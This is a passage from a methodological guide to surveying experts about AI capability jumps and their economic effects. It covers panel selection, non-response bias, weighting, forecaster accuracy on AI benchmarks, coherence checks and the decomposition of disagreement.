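| "Will" | Someone who sees a 5% chance and someone who sees a 45% chance will both answer no. |
| "OpenAI's next model" | It could be a minor update, and a rival could release the important model. |
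| "cause" | Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. |
| "major" | Respondents will choose their own thresholds. |
| "boost" | The word suggests a good outcome and leaves no room for a fall. |
| "the economy and jobs" | Output could rise while employment falls. |
| "soon after" | One respondent may think of weeks and another of years. |
| "its launch" | A limited release to selected companies may or may not count. |

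## Choosing the respondents

Few people can answer all five model questions from their own knowledge. AI researchers and the evaluators who test new models can best judge whether capabilities will jump. Economists, especially those who have studied how firms adopt technology, know more about how a jump would affect productivity and jobs. For questions about emergency orders and new laws, the team needs people who know how governments act, such as former regulators, legislative staff and political scientists.

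The last group is the easiest to choose badly. The AI policy professionals in the survey by Karger and colleagues worked on AI governance at US think tanks and research institutions. Many people in such jobs think mainly about what governments should do rather than what they will do. A lawyer who knew the Commerce Department's powers might have been more likely to foresee the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from using two models.

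Because the questions are conditional, each group can concentrate on what it knows. An economist can say what would follow from a six-month jump in capabilities without knowing how likely the jump is. Asking everyone every question is still worthwhile, because a respondent's answers outside their own field show what they assume about the other steps.

### Tests of expertise

There are five common ways to decide who counts as an expert, and each favours a different kind of person.

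| Test | Tends to favour | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and citations | Established academics | Young researchers; company staff who can't publish their work |
| Position | People with access to unreleased models or to ministers | Independent experts; critics of the institution |
| Nomination by peers | Well-connected people | Outsiders and rival schools of thought |
| Forecasting record | Careful people who revise their forecasts often | Specialists who never enter tournaments |
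| Test questions | People who follow AI news | Experts on older technologies |

Karger and colleagues combined several of these criteria. Most of their economists needed a PhD, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. They also gave respondents a short quiz on the current state of AI, which included a question about how long a software task the best models could complete at least half the time (a few hours, as of August 2025). A quiz like this quickly shows who has kept up, and some teams also weight forecasts by such scores.

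Nomination helps to find people who know a lot but publish little, such as civil servants. But if each person nominates three members of their own school, a starting list of eight sceptics and two optimists grows to 32 sceptics and eight optimists, which looks more authoritative but is no better balanced. The team should record how it found each respondent, so that it can check whether the answers depend on the method of recruitment.

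### Who answers

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After removing people who turned out not to meet the criteria, they kept 121: 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. They also contacted 54 superforecasters, mostly through existing connections, and 38 (70%) completed the survey.

The low response from experts isn't surprising, since the survey took eight hours on average. It paid $100 an hour, which probably appealed more to junior researchers than to famous professors. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group the researchers had set aside for well-known economists. The table compares the participating economists with the *sampling frame*, the list from which the researchers invited people.

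| Characteristic | Participants | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| Under 45 | 59% | 36% |
| In Europe | 60% | 41% |
| In North America | 35% | 55% |
| Women | 17% | 21% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| No paper in a top-five journal | 63% | 44% |

To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economist. They used *raking*, which adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the frame on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats this until it matches on all of them. With only 69 people, they could not match on every characteristic, so they chose years of experience and continent. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest.

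They describe the effect on the results as minimal, but it varied by question. These are the economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario:

| Outcome if AI progress is rapid | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.0% | 55.0% |

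The last change is large. Three percentage points of 270 million adults is about 8 million people, nearly as many as the 10 million lost jobs that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI. They point out that the change lies well within the economists' 10th to 90th percentile range. But that range measures how unsure the economists are about 2050, and gives little information about how much the median depends on who replied. A team that uses weights should report both the weighted and unweighted results.

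### People who don't answer

Weighting can correct an imbalance in respondents' age or location, but it may not correct one in their opinions. *Non-response bias* arises when people who reply would give different answers from people who don't. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy may be more eager to spend a day on a survey about it.

Suppose a team invites 1,000 economists to a survey. 200 of them would put the chance of an abrupt rise in productivity growth at 30%, and the other 800 would put it at 5%, so the average for the whole list is 10%. If 12% of the first group reply and only 2% of the second, the team receives 24 answers of 30% and 16 answers of 5%. The average of those answers is 20%, twice the average for the whole list.

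In general, with *r* for each person's chance of replying and *y* for the answer that person would give,

bias = Cov(r, y) / average r,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the two rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 0.4 points and the average chance of replying is 0.04, so the bias is 10 points. The formula shows why a 3% response rate is risky. With a small denominator, even a weak link between opinion and willingness to reply can distort the average badly.

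If the two camps are equally common among young and old economists, weighting by age does not help. A better check is to phone a random sample of the people who did not reply and ask them a single question. In the example, those 960 economists have an average forecast of 9.6%, so even 50 short calls would probably reveal the bias. A shorter questionnaire should also reduce the bias, because uninterested people would need less effort to take part.

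### Laboratory staff, economists and superforecasters

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does and know what their employers will try next, which gives them an advantage on questions about the next six to twelve months. But they may not be free to use what they know, let alone explain it. They may also own shares whose value depends on how powerful people think AI will become.

The direction of any resulting bias isn't obvious. An employee with shares gains if investors expect great capabilities, but may also gain if governments leave the industry alone because they don't expect mass unemployment. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that in the first three rounds of the monthly LEAP survey, the median expert expected significantly less progress than leaders of the top AI companies had publicly predicted. But the institute found no systematic differences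 between industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. This suggests that ordinary staff, or at least those who join such panels, expect less progress than their leaders do.

Excluding company staff would lose useful knowledge to avoid a bias of unknown size. It is better to ask every respondent about their employer, their holdings in AI companies, any research funding from those companies and any work for governments. The team can then compare company staff's answers to the capability question with those of academic AI researchers. Academics also need to answer the questions about their interests, since some consult for AI companies and others have built careers on a theory that unexpected developments would refute.

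Economists know how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity and why. They are also used to thinking about what offsets a shock, such as falling prices or new kinds of work. But they tend to be less familiar with current models. Only 24 of the 69 economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues came from the group that specialised in AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an economist who last tried one seriously a year ago is picturing a system limited to tasks an eighth as long as those current models can complete. Giving economists a briefing pack and an hour with a current model would help.

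Superforecasters are worth surveying because they are the only group with a forecasting record. They tend to be good at estimating probabilities, and those who did well in one year of the intelligence tournament usually did well in later years too. However, they earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. They also have no stake in AI, which makes them a useful comparison with the specialists.

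### Accuracy on AI questions

The best test so far of specialists against superforecasters on AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

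| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the four outcomes, and superforecasters were further off. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the outcomes count as separate evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the unexpectedly fast progress of language models contributed to all four. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

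Specialists did worse than superforecasters when a technology progressed more slowly than expected. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

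LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five. The previous leaders had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a standard 95% interval around 33% runs from 12% to 62%. The forecast was too low, but the gain in ability may be smaller than it looks.

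METR uses the *time horizon* to measure how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so one model had already nearly reached both forecasts.

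If the horizon kept doubling every four months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September, converted from scores on Epoch AI's general index. This estimate is nearly eight times what the experts expected for the end of the year.

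Such figures are approximate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would barely change the doubling time. An error of that size could reduce a 14-hour horizon to six hours, which is still well above the forecasts.

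METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

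People who work closely with the measurements can still underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too low, though the 95% interval for METR's new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

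Forecasters are sometimes accurate, however. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median forecast was 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

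### From benchmarks to the economy

A respondent who predicted these scores well deserves more attention on the capability question. That record counts for much less on the economic questions, because benchmark scores are only weakly linked to useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its general index.

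Naam makes the same point with company data. The estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times the 80% horizon that OpenAI found on real work inside the company, so that horizon was about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work often depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge. Someone could forecast the benchmark perfectly and still be badly wrong about productivity if they assumed that offices would change at the same speed.

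In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore not have settled the argument about those risks. Short-run accuracy may still help predict long-run accuracy, but this can't be tested yet because nobody knows which of the long-run views are right.

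Ordinary accuracy scores also barely penalize forecasters who never expect a break from trend. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. If an abrupt change comes in one year out of 20, a forecaster who gives it a 0% chance every year will have an average Brier score of 0.05, while one who correctly says 5% will score 0.0475. Telling the two apart would take a very long record, and a team that picked respondents by their scores over a few quiet years could end up with people who never expect a break.

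Past scores are therefore most useful for spotting careless respondents and for judging forecasts of AI capabilities. Surveyors should compare the scores of people who answered the same question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. A forecaster who was wrong by a factor of two on the first rise may have made a smaller mistake than one who was wrong by the same factor on the second.

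### When the answer depends on the panel

For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much global warming would cost the world economy. Ten were economists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the median estimate was a loss of 1.9% of world output and the mean was 3.6%. Natural scientists gave estimates 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

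With a gap that wide, the choice of panel nearly determines the result. If every economist says 1% and every scientist says 20%, a panel of ten economists and five scientists has a mean of 7.3% and a median of 1%. With five economists and ten scientists, the mean is 13.7% and the median is 20%. Using the median, a common way to limit the effect of extreme answers, makes the result depend even more on which group has the majority.

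Neither the scientists nor the economists had seen a world 3°C warmer. The question required knowing both what warming would do to nature, which the scientists knew more about, and how businesses adapt, which the economists knew more about. Forecasting an economic break after an AI upgrade similarly requires knowledge of both AI and how businesses adapt, and neither AI researchers nor economists have seen such a break.

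Discussion may not close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

In the economists' survey, the groups were much closer together than in Nordhaus's. These are their median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045 to 2049, with industry and policy professionals combined as AI experts:

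| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The choice of group matters little for the overall forecast but a good deal for the rapid scenario, which is closest to what the official wants to know. AI experts may expect faster growth because they understand the technology better, or because they know less about what slows an economy down. A combined figure would hide this difference between the groups, which the official needs to ask about.

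### A recommended panel

For the five model questions, about 140 people is a reasonable target:

| Group | Number | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | 40 | 15 company staff, 15 academics, 10 independent evaluators |
| Economy | 40 | 30 economists, at least 10 of them senior; 10 managers who have introduced AI in large organisations |
| Government | 30 | Former regulators, legislative staff, lawyers and political scientists |
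| Superforecasters | 30 | People with a record in at least one tournament |

No company should supply more than five of the 15 company staff, or its plans and culture could dominate the answers. The survey includes the managers because they know what delays a project after the technology works, which few economists or AI researchers see first-hand.

The numbers follow from the margin of error for an average, 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is the number of people in the group. If *s* is 15 percentage points, ten people give a margin of 9.3 points, 40 give 4.6 and 160 give 2.3. Going from ten to 40 is worthwhile, but halving the margin again takes 120 more people in every group. The formula also assumes random sampling, so it leaves out errors from non-response. In the earlier example, non-response alone caused an error of 10 points, and inviting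 more people in the same way would not have reduced it. Beyond about 40 people per group, money is better spent on reminders, higher pay for senior people and calls to those who did not reply.

The team should report each group's results before any total, along with how many people were invited and how many replied. Within each group, the answers on its own subject should come first. If economists put the chance of 4% productivity growth after a capability jump at 5% and AI researchers put it at 25%, the official should see both figures and the reasons for them. If the team also reports a total, it should state each group's weight in it. Otherwise the total will depend on which group replied most.

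### A major release during the survey

New models now appear so often that one is likely to be released while the survey is open. Karger and colleagues collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026. In METR's tests, the best model's 50% time horizon rose from a little over two hours in August 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, by METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. An economist who answered in February could therefore have seen much stronger models than one who answered in October.

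A major model release during the survey could change how experts answer. Limiting fieldwork to two or three weeks and avoiding likely release dates both reduce this problem. Before fieldwork starts, the team should write down what counts as a major release. It should record the time of every answer and send the invitations in random order. If senior people all answer late, a difference between early and late answers could come from seniority instead of the new model.

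After a major release, the team should keep the original answers and ask the same people again. This is far more informative than comparing one group surveyed before the release with a different group surveyed after it. Suppose each group has 40 people and the standard deviation is 15 points. The margin of error for the difference between the two averages is 6.6 points, so the team could easily miss a real shift of five points. If the team instead asks the same 40 people twice and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin is only 1.9 points.

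A release during the survey can also make a question too easy to answer. Question 1 compares new models with a trend line through the record-setting models of 2025 and 2026. If a model nine months ahead of that line were released in January 2027, just before the survey closed, a modest successor in February would probably be at least six months ahead too. The answer to Question 1 would then almost certainly be yes, even if progress had stopped being surprising. The team should then publish the early answers separately, redraw the line to include the January model, and ask the whole panel Question 1 and all the questions that depend on it again.

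## Checking the answers and finding where experts disagree

Before comparing experts with each other, the team has to check that each expert's answers are consistent. An expert's overall forecast should equal the average of their forecasts for each AI scenario, weighted by the probabilities they gave those scenarios. If the overall forecast is far from that average, at least one answer needs review.

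### Coherence checks

As a group, the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues pass this check. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' average probability for each scenario, these come to

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their median overall forecast.

Group figures often match less well, even if every member is coherent. Take three invented economists:

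| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Second | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Third | 70% | 10% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Group | 30% (average) | 4% (median) | 2% (median) | 2.2% (median) |

The first three columns of the group row imply overall growth of 2.6%, not 2.2%. The third economist's answers raise the average probability a lot but barely affect the medians. Errors can also cancel out, so a group may pass the check even if many of its members fail it. The team therefore has to check each person's answers.

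The rule is exact for means and for the probability of an event, but only approximate for medians. Someone who sees a 10% chance of 20% growth and otherwise expects 2% has a mean forecast of 3.8% and a median close to 2%. Medians follow a weaker rule, which is that the overall median can't lie outside the range of the conditional medians. Karger and colleagues removed answers only for breaking this weaker rule.

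The researchers ran seven checks in total, including checks for growth forecasts above 30% or below −2% and for unemployment and employment shares that added up to more than 100%. Experts and superforecasters received a list of their flagged answers and could change or keep them. The check on the weighted average was very loose. As printed, it flags an answer only if the gap between the overall forecast and the implied forecast is more than five times the overall forecast, so someone with an overall growth forecast of 2.5% would pass with an implied forecast of 14%. A limit of half a percentage point would catch more mistakes.

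Another check flagged people who thought AI would push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected. This may catch typing errors, but it also pressures people with a sound minority view. A survey meant to find disagreement should ask them for their reasons instead of suggesting a correction.

The checks made little difference to the overall forecasts. Economists' median growth forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. After revisions, the researchers dropped the 2030 growth forecasts of three of the 69 economists. They dropped those of 106 of the 401 members of the public, whom they had not asked to revise anything. Economists are probably more careful with such questions anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that asking for revisions worked.

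Coherent answers can still be wrong. In a survey about how much AI raises the value of people's work, METR (2026) found anomalies serious enough to warrant removal in only 3% of respondents. It still suspected the estimates were too high, partly because the lowest ones came from its own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual productivity gains.

The example questions in this guide ask for productivity forecasts only on the condition that Question 1 resolves yes, or that it resolves no, so there is no overall forecast to check them against. The team should add one question on the overall chance of 4% productivity growth, counted from whichever start date applies. The rule is exact for probabilities, so the team can ask experts about any gap above about five percentage points.

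### Negative variances

People's answers can also be incoherent in a subtler way, in how much uncertainty they express. Statisticians measure spread by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the *standard deviation*. Karger and colleagues had no 10th and 90th percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and worked out the combined scenario's spread from the other answers.

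Let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, and let *m* and *V* be the mean and variance of the growth forecast in each case. The overall variance is

V(all) = p × V(rapid) + (1 − p) × V(other) + p(1 − p) × (m(rapid) − m(other))².

The first two terms are the respondent's uncertainty within the scenarios, and the last is the spread from not knowing which scenario will happen. Rearranging gives V(other).

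Suppose a respondent's percentiles for growth are 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8% overall, and 2.4%, 5.0% and 7.6% in the rapid scenario, which has a 20% chance. On a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the variances are about 1.0 and 4.1. The mean for the other scenarios must be 1.9% to give 2.5% overall. Then

V(other) = (1.03 − 0.82 − 1.56) / 0.8 ≈ −1.7.

A variance can't be negative, so no set of beliefs fits these answers on a normal curve. The respondent gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and thinks growth would then have an even chance of exceeding 5%. Growth above 5% must therefore be at least 10% likely, but the overall forecast gives that less than a 1% chance.

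Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions were incoherent in this way, depending on the question and date, though their appendix gives 6% to 16%. Some of these economists may have been coherent. For example, someone who sees a 95% chance of growth around 2.5% and a 5% chance of growth around 20% has a 90th percentile of about 4%. A normal curve fitted to that person's percentiles misses the extreme outcome, and the variance comes out negative.

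The researchers excluded the incoherent distributions from the later analysis. This could bias the results, because the formula is most likely to fail for people who think rapid progress would greatly change growth. A team should run the analysis with and without these distributions, or ask those respondents for the missing percentiles.

### Splitting the variance

Once the answers are coherent, the team can ask how much of their total spread comes from disagreement and what the disagreement is about. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and then a growth rate *Y* from the forecaster's distribution for that scenario. Let μ be the mean of all such growth rates and μₛ the mean within scenario *s*. For any draw,

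Y − μ = (Y − μₛ) + (μₛ − μ).

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2(Y − μₛ)(μₛ − μ), averages zero because Y − μₛ averages zero within each scenario. What remains is the *law of total variance*:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenario means.

Doing the same for forecasters splits each part into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. In the second part, uncertainty contributes d² times the average of p(1 − p), and disagreement contributes d² times the variance of *p* across forecasters, where *d* is the gap between the two scenario means.

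Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, show how this works. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 6% ± 2 | 2% ± 1 |
| Ben | 20% | 3% ± 2 | 2% ± 1 |

The average chance of rapid progress is 30%. Ana's estimate accounts for two-thirds of it, so the mean for the rapid scenario is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 3 = 5%, and *d* is 3 points.

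| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 0.3 × 2² + 0.7 × 1² | 1.90 | 43% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 0.3 × (⅔ × 1² + ⅓ × 2²) | 0.60 | 14% |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | ½ × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) × 3² | 1.80 | 41% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.1² × 3² | 0.09 | 2% |

Ana thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ben does, but this disagreement makes up only 2% of the total. Their disagreement about growth in the rapid scenario makes up nearly seven times as much.

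Swapping their answers gives a less lopsided result. Ana's overall mean is 3.6% and Ben's is 2.2%, a gap of 1.4 points. Ben's forecast would rise by 0.2 points if he adopted only Ana's probability, and by 0.6 points if he adopted only her growth forecast for the rapid scenario. The remaining 0.6 points appear only if he adopts both. The team should do this swap as well, because it breaks down the gap between two people's overall forecasts, which the variance split doesn't do directly.

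### What the economists disagreed about

Karger and colleagues applied the four-way split to all their groups. These are some of the results, as percentages of the total variance:

| Forecast | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth 2030, economists | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
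| GDP growth 2050, economists | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Labour force share 2050, economists | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Labour force share 2050, AI experts | 34.0 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

Most of the spread in the forecasts for growth in 2030 comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what growth would be within a given scenario, and 2% is about which scenario will happen.

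Disagreement between experts can account for more of the variance in forecasts than individual uncertainty. It made up over 60% of the variance in AI experts' forecasts of the labour force in 2050. Across all questions in the monthly LEAP survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation to individual uncertainty and half to disagreement.

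Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Of the 16.1% for 2030, 10.5 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Economists who disagree about growth in a world of slow AI progress may be thinking of tariffs or immigration rather than AI. They do disagree more under the rapid scenario, where the standard deviation between their mean forecasts is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 otherwise. To isolate AI's effect, a team should analyse the difference between each person's rapid and slow forecasts, which removes views about the economy that apply to both.

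The 0.3% is small partly because economists expect, on average, that the rapid scenario would add only about one percentage point to growth. If a panel thinks that AI matters little for growth, even strong disagreement about AI progress can't contribute much to the variance. For 2030, the mismatch between the scenario dates and the growth forecast dates also reduces the figure. The 2050 forecasts avoid this problem, but by then a world in which AI progress was slow until 2030 has had twenty years to catch up.

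### Is the dispute about AI or economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham compared 14 published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". At the low end, Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over only 4.6% of tasks in ten years and expects it to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh project economic growth of about 18% a year if machines can do all work within 20 years. The two forecasts are based on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

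Acemoglu's arithmetic shows that assumptions about the technology can't explain the whole gap between his forecast and Korinek and Suh's. He gets the 4.6% by multiplying the share of tasks AI can help with (20%) by the share of those that firms will find it profitable to automate (23%). Raising the first share to 100% multiplies the ten-year productivity gain by five, from 0.71% to about 3.6%. Raising the second to 100% as well brings the ten-year gain to about 15%, still less than one year of growth in Korinek and Suh's model. Most of the remaining gap comes from the economic models. Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing tasks, while in Korinek and Suh's model machines end the shortage of labour, so output can keep accelerating.

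However, Acemoglu designed the formula for modest changes and might not use it if AI could do everything. Published forecasts can't show what he would expect in that case, but researchers can ask him in a survey. Some models also produce results their creators don't believe. Epoch AI's GATE model projects growth of 30% a year, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the US within ten years.

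Two simpler comparisons support Karger and colleagues. In February 2026, LEAP asked other economists some of the same questions. Their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey, but their median overall growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. In the original survey, economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast that 60.0% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, and the others forecast 58.0%. If beliefs about AI progress drove these answers, the first group's forecast should be lower. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario forecast 53.3%, and the rest forecast 60.0%.

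Karger and colleagues caution that the analysis may count some disagreements about AI as disagreements about economics, for two reasons. Each scenario bundles several abilities, from research to robotics, so two people may picture different AI under the same label. Even if they picture the same thing, one may expect progress to barely reach the rapid scenario and the other may expect it to go far beyond. The researchers think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

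The two sides also studied different people. Few of the economists surveyed hold views as extreme as the highest published forecasts, and including more people who do would widen the disagreement about AI. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that things would "go bananas" if computers could do everything humans can. The rapid scenario stops short of that, so the economists' forecast of 3.5% growth doesn't directly contradict Cunningham. A fourth scenario in which AI can do every job would test whether the economists and Cunningham agree.

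### The METR pilot

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey that used conditional forecasts to locate a disagreement. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, and then the chance of extreme effects on society if it did.

The survey measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to develop a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

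If effective compute grew by a factor of *g* each year, it grew by *g*⁶ over those six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow by *g*³ each year. With an illustrative *g* of 10, a threefold acceleration therefore means that effective compute grows 1,000-fold a year, not 30-fold. In this guide's terms, this is a four-year discontinuity, because six years of progress happen in two.

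No single benchmark suits models this far apart, so the definition relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models were equally valuable. It also allowed developers about three months to adapt old algorithms to more computing power.

| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms humans on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

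The condition reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate. Other conditions worked less well. Many participants already expected AI to beat humans by 2027 at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, so that condition was not very informative. The surveyed experts thought acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

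The coherence rule suggests why only one group moved. If the superforecasters' medians were one person's beliefs, that person would give the research milestone at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% already accounts for the full 8%. The experts' figures would fit someone who was almost certain that AI would reach the milestone, or someone who thought it had little to do with acceleration. Medians from only eight experts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

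Participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. Because their estimates rose by similar proportions, it could widen in percentage points. If both doubled, for example, 18% would become 36%, while 0.4% would become only 0.8%.

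Participants in the pilot agreed much more about when AI research would accelerate than about what acceleration would do to society. This result is closer to the view of Karger and colleagues than to Cunningham's. METR calls the results only suggestive and warns that some medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Using the written reasons

The team can see from the numbers where two people disagree, but needs their written reasons to find out why. In the pilot, experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split on this. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from different readings of the question. But superforecasters also doubted that AGI would transform energy use, because of physical barriers and human intervention. Clearer wording would not remove that disagreement,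 because it is about how the world works.

It helps to sort disagreements into three kinds, since each needs a different follow-up. The answers in this table are invented.

| Two respondents write | What differs | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardly any firms use AI agents" / "Most large firms already do" | Facts | Send both the same figures and ask again |
| "Factories took decades to use electricity well" / "Software spreads in weeks" | Models | Ask each what evidence would change their mind |
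| "I pictured a better chatbot" / "I pictured a replacement for office staff" | Reading of the question | Specify the capability and ask again |

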